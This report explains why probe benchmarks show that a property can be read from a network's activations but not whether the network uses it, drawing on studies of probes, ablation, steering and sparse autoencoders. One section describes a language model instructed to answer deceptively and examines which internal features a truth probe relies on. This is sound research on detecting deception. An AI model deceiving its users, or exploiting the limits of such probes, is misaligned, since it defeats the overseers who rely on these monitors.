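# Why probe benchmarks do not test mechanistic understanding

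## What probes do and what a mechanistic explanation says

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the internal parts and operations that produce a given behaviour. Probing is a simpler and older technique. A researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property of an input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from the numbers inside a network. Researchers often test a new interpretability tool by building a probe with it and checking whether that probe predicts better than an ordinary one. Whether the result is evidence of mechanistic understanding depends on what a probe measures and what a mechanistic explanation is.

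### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic steps. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way. They depend on the input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts with a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each token. A stack of layers then revises these lists, and the model uses the final ones to predict the next token.

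Most current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer adds to a running total instead of replacing it. Researchers call this total the residual stream. A survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the update at layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h is the stream, and h′ is the stream after the attention block's output has been added. Attn is the attention block, which mostly moves information between token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block that processes each position separately. The stream at any depth equals the starting numbers plus everything that earlier blocks have added. The stream is therefore the obvious place to look for what the network has computed so far, though it may also hold information that no later block uses.

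### Probes and how to score them

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on a large set of yes-or-no tasks, and one of these makes a convenient example: given an athlete's name, does the athlete play basketball? The researcher runs the model on many names and records the activations at the last token of each, by which point the model has processed the whole name. Each recorded list, or vector, gets the label 1 for a basketball player and 0 for anyone else. A linear probe then computes

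p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In this formula, h is the activation vector, w holds one weight for each of its dimensions, and b is the bias, a single number. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the estimated probability of "basketball". Training adjusts w and b to minimize a loss, which is −log p for a case labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) for a case labelled 0, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. This procedure is called logistic regression. Geometrically, it fits a flat boundary through the space of activations, meant to separate the basketball players from the other cases.

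Training a probe does not change the network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed at many points. They fitted probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict what each photograph showed. The error fell from 94 per cent after the first block to 31 per cent after the sixteenth, although the comparison between depths is slightly rough because they averaged over image positions to keep the probes small. Later layers cannot contain information about the picture that earlier layers lacked, but they arrange it in a way that is easier for a linear classifier to use. A good probe score therefore establishes feature access, the ability to read a given property from the activations, but a poor score does not prove that the information is missing.

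Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC. It equals the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe for basketball players gives three players the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two other athletes 0.6 and 0.2. The probe ranks five of the six possible player and non-player pairs correctly, for an AUROC of about 0.83. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving all five would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though no player would then score above 0.5. Researchers compute the AUROC on cases held back from training, since a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training data.

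### Sparse autoencoders, dense probes and sparse probes

A single dimension of the activations seldom corresponds to one recognisable concept, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It is a separate model that learns, without labels, to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few active components, called latents, from a large dictionary. An encoder converts the activation vector h into a long list z of latent values. A decoder multiplies each value by that latent's direction and adds the results to approximate h. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total size of the latent values. The penalty keeps most of them at zero. After training, a person or a language model assigns meanings to latents by inspecting the texts that activate them most strongly. One SAE that Kantamneni and colleagues used has about 131,000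 latents, of which roughly 114 are active at a time. One latent responds to mentions of living rooms, and another to materials for scientific experiments.

A dense probe applies the formula above to the raw activations and can put weight on every dimension. A sparse probe is limited to a few latents. To choose them, Kantamneni and colleagues averaged each latent's value over the positive training examples and over the negative ones, and kept the latents whose two averages differed most. They kept 16 for easier interpretation and 128 for performance, then fitted logistic regression on those latents alone. Both probes are linear and learn from the same labels, but their inputs differ.

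The sparse probe is appealing because someone can look up the descriptions of its sixteen latents and see what the probe relies on, which isn't possible with several thousand weights on unnamed dimensions. But this doesn't show whether the network relies on the same latents.

### What a mechanistic explanation commits its author to

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), which the philosopher Carl Craver co-wrote, reports a minimal definition: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. A pattern of correlations is not a mechanism, and a model that covers only inputs, outputs and the factors that modulate them does not explain how a system works. Craver and David Kaplan call such a model "phenomenal" because it describes what the system does but leaves out the internal causes.

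Sources differ on how much internal detail a mechanistic explanation needs. Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007), as quoted in Baumgartner and Casini's *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025), says that a good explanation of this kind describes all the relevant components and only those. Hardly any account of a large neural network comes close to that standard. The encyclopedia entry allows explanations to be more or less complete for different purposes, as long as they convey some detail of the underlying mechanism.

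James Woodward, another philosopher, emphasised change. The entry quotes his 2002 conditions for a model of a mechanism. The model must describe organised parts, and the rule it gives for each part must continue to hold under interventions. It must be possible to change one part's rule without changing the others. The model must also show how the overall output would vary if someone altered the parts or their inputs.

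Following these sources, this report uses "mechanistic explanation" to mean an account of what specific parts of the network do and how they connect, with predictions of what would happen under stated interventions. The "circuits" of interpretability research fit this definition. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a portion of the network's computation whose nodes are components or internal features and whose edges are the flows of information between them.

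A task from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, illustrates such a commitment. The model is given a lower price, an upper price and an item's price, and must answer whether the item's price falls between the other two. Suppose someone proposes that one part of the activations carries the result of comparing the item's price with the lower price, another part carries the comparison with the upper price, and a later component produces "yes" only when both comparisons come out right. To test this, researchers can use an item at 8 dollars with limits of 5 and 10, and replace the lower-price part of the activations with the same part from a question in which the item's price was below the lower limit. If the answer does not change to "no", the explanation is wrong as it stands, however well it matches the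 model's ordinary answers. Researchers call this replacement an interchange intervention, and they call removing or neutralising a component an ablation.

In the broad sense, an intervention is a deliberate change to an input or to internal activations, made to see what follows. Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, defines it more strictly. To find out whether X causes Y, the experimenter needs a "surgical" change to X. The intervention alone must set the value of X, and it must not affect Y except through X. No other cause of Y may cause the intervention, and Y's remaining causes must stay the same.

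The standard illustration is a barometer. Low air pressure lowers the needle and also brings storms, so a low reading is good evidence that a storm is coming. Pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm. In Judea Pearl's notation, P(storm | low reading) is higher than P(storm), but P(storm | do(low reading)) equals P(storm), where "do" means setting the reading by intervention. A probe's score is based on observed activations, so it cannot show on its own whether those activations cause the model's behavior, as air pressure causes the storm, or only correlate with it, as the needle does.

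Neural networks suit intervention experiments far better than brains do, because a researcher can record and overwrite any activation. The conditions these experiments depend on can still fail, because overwriting some activations may disturb other information that the same numbers carry, and the output may change for that reason. Similarly, a pill with no active ingredient may help a patient who expects it to work.

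Craver also proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. As The Brains Blog's *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises it, changing the part should change the behaviour of the whole, and vice versa. Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that nobody can manipulate a whole and its own part independently, as a proper intervention requires. This is a serious problem for a definition of a working part, but less so for using the two-way check as a practical rule for gathering evidence. Probing resembles half of that check, since it shows that activations vary with some property across inputs. It omits the other half, which is to change the activations and observe the behaviour.

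### Outputs, activations and altered activations

Evidence about a model therefore comes in three kinds, which the price task can illustrate. Behavioural evidence comes from inputs and outputs only. For example, a tester asks the model a thousand price questions and counts the correct answers. Rewording a question to see whether the answer changes is an intervention on the input, but the evidence is still behavioural because the tester never looks inside the model. Collecting this evidence takes few resources and requires no access to the model's internals. Its weakness, as Barez and colleagues point out, is that two models with identical answers can compute them in very different ways, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that happens to work on the test.

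To get evidence of feature access, a researcher might train a probe on one layer's activations to predict whether the item costs more than the lower limit. A high AUROC on new questions would show that a linear classifier can read this fact from that layer.

To gather interventional evidence, a researcher changes the network's activations and records the effect on its answer. Only this kind of evidence bears directly on what the network uses. Barez and colleagues call an analysis "mechanistic" only if it examines a model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. An ordinary probe meets only the first requirement. A successful intervention is still not enough for an explanation, because it can show that a component matters without showing what the component does or what else contributes.

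### Distribution shift and the claim at issue

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which a method was fitted or checked and the cases on which it is used. The new cases are called "out-of-distribution". For example, someone who times the drive to work every morning in August will have a good estimate for August but a poor one for September, when the schools reopen. Huang and colleagues produced a shift in the price task by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The arithmetic is the same, so a sound method should still work, but changes like this lowered the model's accuracy.

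The claim at issue is that mechanistic explanations extrapolate better than behavioural evidence, meaning that they remain a better guide to what a model will do on inputs unlike those already tested. Roughly, someone who knows how the model produces its answers can ask whether the same process still operates on a new input, whereas a record of past answers covers only inputs similar to those already tested. This matters in practice because, as Huang and colleagues note, behavioural tests can rarely be comprehensive when the space of possible inputs is so large.

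Probe comparisons look like a fair test of this claim. SAEs are among the best-known products of mechanistic interpretability, and Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if SAEs advance the field's goal of understanding networks, they should improve performance on a real task that is hard to fake. Probing is useful in practice, it produces a clear score, and researchers can repeat it on shifted data. Readers can therefore easily take a win for the sparse probe as support for mechanistic understanding, and a win for the dense probe as evidence that such understanding adds nothing when conditions change.

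## Why a network may not use what a probe can read

Neither conclusion follows from a probe score, and a made-up network small enough to check by hand shows why. Suppose it sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Each review has a concept c, which is +1 if the reviewer liked the film and −1 if not, and a surface cue s, which is +1 if the review contains an exclamation mark and −1 if it does not. In the training data, c and s agree in 95 per cent of reviews. The network's hidden layer has two units, which store both values, and the output copies the second unit:

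h₁ = c, h₂ = s, output = h₂

This network correctly classifies 95 per cent of reviews like those in its training data. However, it relies on a spurious correlation, an association that helps prediction in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

Now someone trains a linear probe to detect c from the two hidden units. Because c and s disagree in 5 per cent of the training reviews, the probe must put more weight on h₁ than on h₂ to label every review correctly. It learns to do so and reaches 100 per cent accuracy. The developers then move the network to another website, where people use exclamation marks for both praise and complaint, and agreement between c and s falls to 50 per cent. The probe still labels every review correctly because h₁ still equals c, but its labels now match the network's output only half the time because the output still copies s.

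| | c and s agree in 95% of cases | c and s agree in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for c, scored on c | 100% | 100% |
| Probe for c, scored on the network's output | 95% | 50% |
| "The output copies s", scored on the network's output | 100% | 100% |

Someone who knows that the network's output copies s can predict the output every time on both websites. But they cannot beat the probe at detecting c, because the probe already has a perfect score. A benchmark that measures only detection of c would therefore show no benefit from knowing the mechanism, even though that knowledge is what predicts the network's behaviour after the shift.

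Ablation shows that the network uses h₂ and not h₁, because setting h₁ to zero changes no output, while setting h₂ to zero removes the output. Comparing probe scores does not show this, because a probe for s would also score 100 per cent. The problem is not linear classifiers themselves, since a probe trained on the network's own outputs instead of c would find h₂ in this example.

Real networks also store information that their task does not require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a linguistic property, such as verb tense or whether the subject was singular, with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes for the property performed similarly on both.

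### Control tasks and description length

In the toy network, the probe's accuracy at least reflects something that the hidden layer stores in a simple form. A more powerful probe may instead have learned the task on its own. Activations usually preserve the identity of the word they came from, so a probe with enough capacity can memorise words and their labels.

To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a meaningless task to compare with a real one. They trained the probes on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for every occurrence, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising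 each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to recover from the first.

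*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to control tasks. A control task gives a word the same tag everywhere, whereas "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. The ideal model for a control task therefore only memorises, and the task hardly resembles language. Researchers still use control tasks, with labels adapted to the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one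 model and 0.26 for another, so they had detected more than position.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how much effort a probe needs. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe, sending a label to which it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.015 bits at p = 0.99. But Bob does not start with the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

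The "variational" code adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the total. The "online" code avoids sending the weights. Alice sends Bob a small block of labels uncompressed, they both train the same probe on it, and Alice uses that probe to compress the next, larger block. They repeat this until Bob has every label. If the activations and labels are related in a simple way, even the early probes predict well and the total number of bits stays small.

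Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. The codelengths below are for the variational code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

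At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags differed by less than six points, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to encode. The online code gave nearly the same result, with 96 thousand bits for the real tags and 515 thousand for the random ones. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags still had the shorter code.

Both methods give better evidence that a feature is accessible, but neither tests whether the network uses it. In the toy network, a probe for c needs only one working weight and a few examples, so its code would be very short even though the output does not depend on h₁.

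### Amnesic probing

An ablation can also target a piece of information instead of a component. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's final activations. Then they deleted the directions the classifier relied on by projecting the activations onto the space perpendicular to those directions. They repeated this with new classifiers trained on what was left until a classifier could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

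Deleting directions can harm a model's performance whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94 per cent before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
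| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Part of speech gives the clearest positive result, because deleting it did far more harm than deleting random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the fall to 7 per cent suggests, because deleting random directions did nearly as much harm. Phrase boundaries matter most here. Probes detected them with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy, compared with about 59 per cent for always guessing the more common label, yet deleting them did not hurt word prediction at all.

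Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done (a rank correlation of about 0.09). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase boundaries alone show that a high probe score does not guarantee that the network uses the property.

The task was also unusually easy, because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 per cent to 56.9, and doing the same for phrase ends lowered it to 56.2. Removing random directions lowered it only to 57.5 and 57.3, so information about phrase boundaries helped slightly with the harder task. With the word hidden, removing this information had the largest effect in the middle layers, so BERT may have stopped using it before the final layer.

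A failure to find an effect is also hard to interpret for other reasons. The procedure removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers sometimes recovered a property after its deletion. Barez and colleagues add that a network may hold the same information in several places, so unchanged behaviour does not prove that the information is unused. In *Stories in Space* (2026), pushing a model's activations along a probe's direction at a single layer did not change its behaviour, and probes at later layers showed that the change in activations faded within a few layers. When the push covered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. Someone who tested only one layer might have concluded that the direction was irrelevant.

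### Why unregularised probes favour quiet directions

Sometimes the network does use the property, but the probe points in the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) traces one cause to how researchers fit probes. Its analysis covers regression probes, which predict a number, such as a person's year of birth, instead of a yes or no.

The derivation describes activations by their principal directions. These are perpendicular axes chosen so that positions along different axes are uncorrelated across the dataset, which makes it possible to work out the probe's weight on each axis separately. For one such direction, let z_j be the position of example j along it and f_j the number to predict, both shifted to average zero over n examples. The fitted weight w minimises

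Σ_j (w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets its strength. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and with λ above 0 it is ridge regression, a common form of regularisation. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w(Σ z_j² + λ) = Σ z_j f_j, and dividing both sides by n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

The covariance here is between the position along the direction and the target, and the variance is that of the activations along the direction. Without the penalty, a small covariance still produces a large weight if the variance is much smaller. In a sample of size n, even a direction unrelated to the target will have a chance covariance with it of about σ_v σ_f / √n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the activations along the direction and of the target. Dividing by the variance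 σ_v² gives a weight of about σ_f / (σ_v √n), which grows without limit as σ_v shrinks.

For example, a linear probe might be fit by least squares to 10,000 examples, with a target whose standard deviation is 1. An informative direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target gets a weight of 0.5. An irrelevant direction with standard deviation 0.001 has a variance of 0.000001 and, by chance, a covariance of about 0.00001 with the target, so its weight is about 10, twenty times larger. A ridge penalty of λ = 100 reduces the weights to about 0.495 and 0.001.

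The huge weight does little harm to the probe's predictions because it multiplies a quantity that hardly varies, but it dominates the probe's direction. Intervening along that direction therefore mostly changes something the network may never use.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. One was a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state, so the probe's target was those three probabilities. The other was the language model Llama-2-7B, and the target was people's birth years. They gave this model a prompt such as "[name] was born in 19" and carried out an interchange intervention along the probe's direction, using a person born in another decade as the source. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its answer should move to the other person's decade.

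The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the network's output after an intervention and the output it should give. The probe loss is the squared error of the probe's predictions. For comparison, Emneby and colleagues fitted a direction (or, for the small transformer, a plane) by its causal effect, without training it to predict the target.

| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to the causally fitted direction |
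|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unregularised probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| | Causally fitted | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| | Causally fitted | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

On both networks, the probe that predicted best was close to useless for intervention. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the causally fitted one, and on Llama-2-7B, intervening with it gave the same loss as not intervening. The ridge probes predicted less well, but their directions were much closer to the causal one. Control over Llama-2-7B was still only partial, since the losses are in squared decades and a loss of 6.4 means a typical error of about two and a half decades.

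Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored the probes behind these figures on the same full datasets. This matters less for the small transformer, because its data contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. For Llama-2-7B, it makes the unregularised probe look better than it is. In a separate check with a fifth of the data held back, that probe's loss rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Held-out testing would therefore have exposed the bad probe on Llama-2-7B, but not on the small transformer, where the unregularised probe still predicted held-out cases about ten times better than the ridge probe and still had almost no effect under intervention.

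Emneby and colleagues also gave the ridge probes an advantage by choosing λ by intervention loss. Choosing it by predictive accuracy could produce a different probe. Most probes used in practice are logistic classifiers, which the derivation does not cover.

### Taking a truth probe apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that does find a direction the model uses, and asked which parts of the probe matter. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively. An existing truth probe separated true statements from false ones in the model's activations with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents to break the probe into smaller parts.

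They ranked the latents by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's and, separately, by gradient, which measures how much a small change in the latent's value would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance would produce fewer than one, so the two rankings are related, but most of the latents closest to the probe were not among those to which the answer was most sensitive.

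Tiwari and colleagues then ablated groups of latents by subtracting their contributions from the residual stream, and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 latents that were high in both rankings flipped 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing latents high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6 per cent, and removing random latents flipped 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from a general breakdown. Removing the probe-only latents changed fewer answers than removing the shared ones, but shifted the probe's reading about five times as much.

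The gap is smaller on fresh data. When Tiwari and colleagues built the rankings on half of the statements and measured flips on the other half, the shared latents flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, the probe-only latents 8.5 per cent and the random ones 1 per cent. The order is the same, but the probe-only latents still had a clear effect. The flips also did not make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent.

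Alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which latents affected the answers, partly because it does not measure how strongly a latent is active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 latents by their contribution to the probe's reading, which takes activity into account, removing them flipped 17.6 per cent of answers. Removing the 16 latents with the largest gradients flipped only 5.4 per cent, so ranking by gradient alone was no better than ranking by alignment. These results come from one layer of one model, with one sparse autoencoder.

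### Probe directions that do steer

Removing the truth probe's whole direction, instead of selected latents, flipped 18.1 per cent of answers. This direction was both readable and used by the network, and the same was true, to a fair extent, of the ridge probes' directions for birth year. Several studies have examined how often networks use the directions that probes can read. They did this by steering, adding a multiple of a direction to the activations and measuring the change in output.

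Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions in three language models, ranging from probes that correct for how activations vary within each class to the plain difference between the average activations of positive and negative examples. Stronger regularisation moves a probe towards this mean difference. Emneby and colleagues' formula implies the same, because with a very large λ the weights become proportional to the covariances, which for a yes-or-no label are proportional to the difference in means.

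The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference, but the best steering directions were always closer to the mean difference. When both were set to disturb unrelated text equally, the best probe for truthfulness shifted the model's answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference.

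Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, restricted probes to directions that affect the model's output. They measured how strongly the output responds to small movements along different directions and kept the 128 with the largest response. Across four models, steering improved by 17 to 118 per cent, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. Most of what ordinary probes could detect was therefore also available in directions that affect the output, but ordinary probe training does not favour those directions.

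The same study found that a direction's effect depends heavily on the input and on where one intervenes. For the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva estimated how much pushing along a direction for "green" would raise the chance of the answer "green". The estimated effect was 3.2 times larger at the word "green" than at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. In some contexts, pushing along a concept's direction made words for that concept less likely.

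Successful steering is not conclusive either. Barez and colleagues note that an intervention can produce the expected behaviour through pathways unrelated to the mechanism under study. Swapping in values from another real input, as in the birth-year test, reduces this risk because it avoids activations that never occur naturally. To learn whether a network uses what a probe detects, a researcher has to intervene on that network at more than one layer, using the kind of input in question, and compare the effect with that of intervening along random directions.

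## How probes were compared on new data

Two of the best-known tests of sparse autoencoders, both from early 2025, compared sparse and dense probes trained on the same labelled examples. The researchers checked which probes predicted the labels better, including on examples of a new kind, but did not intervene on a network. Both teams expected the sparse probes to have an advantage, but the dense probes did better. The teams shared members, so their results are not fully independent. Other researchers have compared probes with language models that read only the text.

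### Why researchers expected sparse probes to win

The expectation is based on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others when many would fit the training data. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained that a probe can learn noise (patterns that exist only in its training examples), spurious correlations, or the true signal, which holds everywhere. With enough data, a probe stops fitting noise, so its performance after the data shifts depends on how much it relies on spurious correlations.

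A dense probe has enough weights to fit spurious differences between the classes. On Gemma-2-9B, the model both teams used, it has 3,584 weights. When there are fewer training examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A sparse probe with 16 latents has only 16 weights. If the dictionary contains latents for violence and for weapons, a probe for harmful requests could use those and have few weights left to fit a slight difference in punctuation between the harmful and harmless examples.

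Counting its weights, however, makes a probe on 16 latents look more restricted than it is. The researcher picks those latents from a dictionary of thousands or even a million, and in a small sample some will differ between the two classes by chance. The argument also assumes that a few latents can express the target, and that the dictionary represents the true signal more cleanly than spurious patterns. Smith and colleagues came to doubt both assumptions after seeing their results. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts even in a perfect dictionary, and a dictionary may well also have a latent for a spurious pattern such as punctuation.

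### Sparse and dense probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks. Besides the athletes' sports, the tasks covered whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether a tweet expresses happiness. The team ran the main experiments on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where the ordinary probes did best, and repeated the core ones on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Every task had at least 100 test examples, and the average was almost 2,000.

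The sparse probes were compared with five methods that used the raw activations. These were the dense probe, logistic regression on a limited number of principal directions, a nearest-neighbour method (which labels each case like the most similar training cases), a method that combines many decision trees, and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who has to choose a probing method before seeing the test results, because with so many methods, picking the best sparse probe by its test score would reward luck. For each task, the practitioner picks the method with the highest AUROC on separate validation data, then records its AUROC on the test data. The team ran this procedure once with the five baselines alone and once with sparse probes added, to measure how much sparse probes help someone who already has the baselines. They called it the "quiver of arrows",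 where each arrow is a method.

Having an extra probe to choose from can lower the test score. Suppose the dense probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and a sparse probe scores 0.92, so the practitioner switches to the sparse probe. If the dense probe scores 0.90 on the test data and the sparse probe scores 0.89, the practitioner's test score is 0.01 lower than it would have been without the sparse probe.

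Under ordinary conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The team was not surprised, because a helpful bias matters little when there is plenty of data, so they then tried four harder regimes.

| Regime | What varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | Baselines with and without sparse probes | No gain from sparse probes |
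| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positive cases, from 5% to 95% | Baselines with and without sparse probes | No gain from sparse probes |
| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped training labels, from 0 to 50% | Dense probe against one sparse probe | No gain from the sparse probe |
| Covariate shift | 8 tasks, each with 300 altered test examples | Dense probe against one sparse probe | Dense probe better |

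The last two regimes needed a direct comparison because the practitioner's method of choosing works only if the validation data resemble the test data, and flipped labels and shifted inputs both make them differ. In the first two regimes, the practitioner picked sparse probes fairly often, for up to 40 tasks, but doing so did not improve performance on average.

Covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the question stays the same, is the regime most relevant to the claim about extrapolation. For three of the eight tasks, the team changed the language of the text. For another three, about historical figures, they altered the names or substituted cartoon characters. For the other two, they used existing, harder versions of a grammar task and a logical-entailment task. Eight tasks is a small sample, and nobody knows how well they represent the shifts that would occur in deployment.

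The team suspected that the sparse probes did badly here because some latents had picked up spurious correlations. To test this, they took probes with eight latents on three of the tasks and had a language model rank the latents by relevance, based on written descriptions of each latent. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. Both gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the shift.

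Examining the latents gave a better explanation. One task was to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room". One latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the team translated the test examples into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. The latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. Its description was plausible but too broad, and someone relying on it would have expected the probe to work in French too.

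### How early advantages shrank

Several results looked better for SAEs at first. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset when the probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on a random sample of their tasks. Sparse probes beat the baselines 19.6 per cent of the time when they used the whole prompt, compared with 2.2 per cent when they used only the last token.

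But the baselines still saw only the last token. To give them the whole prompt as well, the team built an attention probe, which scores a prompt as

score = Σ_t a_t (v · h_t), where a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

Here h_t is the activation vector at token t. The learned vector v scores each token for the property, and the learned vector q determines how much each token counts. The weights a_t sum to 1, so the result is a weighted average in which a few informative tokens can dominate. When Kantamneni and colleagues added this probe and let both the sparse probes and their competitors use either the last token or the whole prompt, the sparse probes' win rate dropped to 8.7 per cent.

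SAEs also seemed especially good at exposing faults in datasets. In a task to distinguish human-written from AI-written text, one latent reached an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones often in a space, so a probe could do well without detecting anything about authorship. The team later found the same fault without an SAE, when they ran the dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and it responded most to punctuation.

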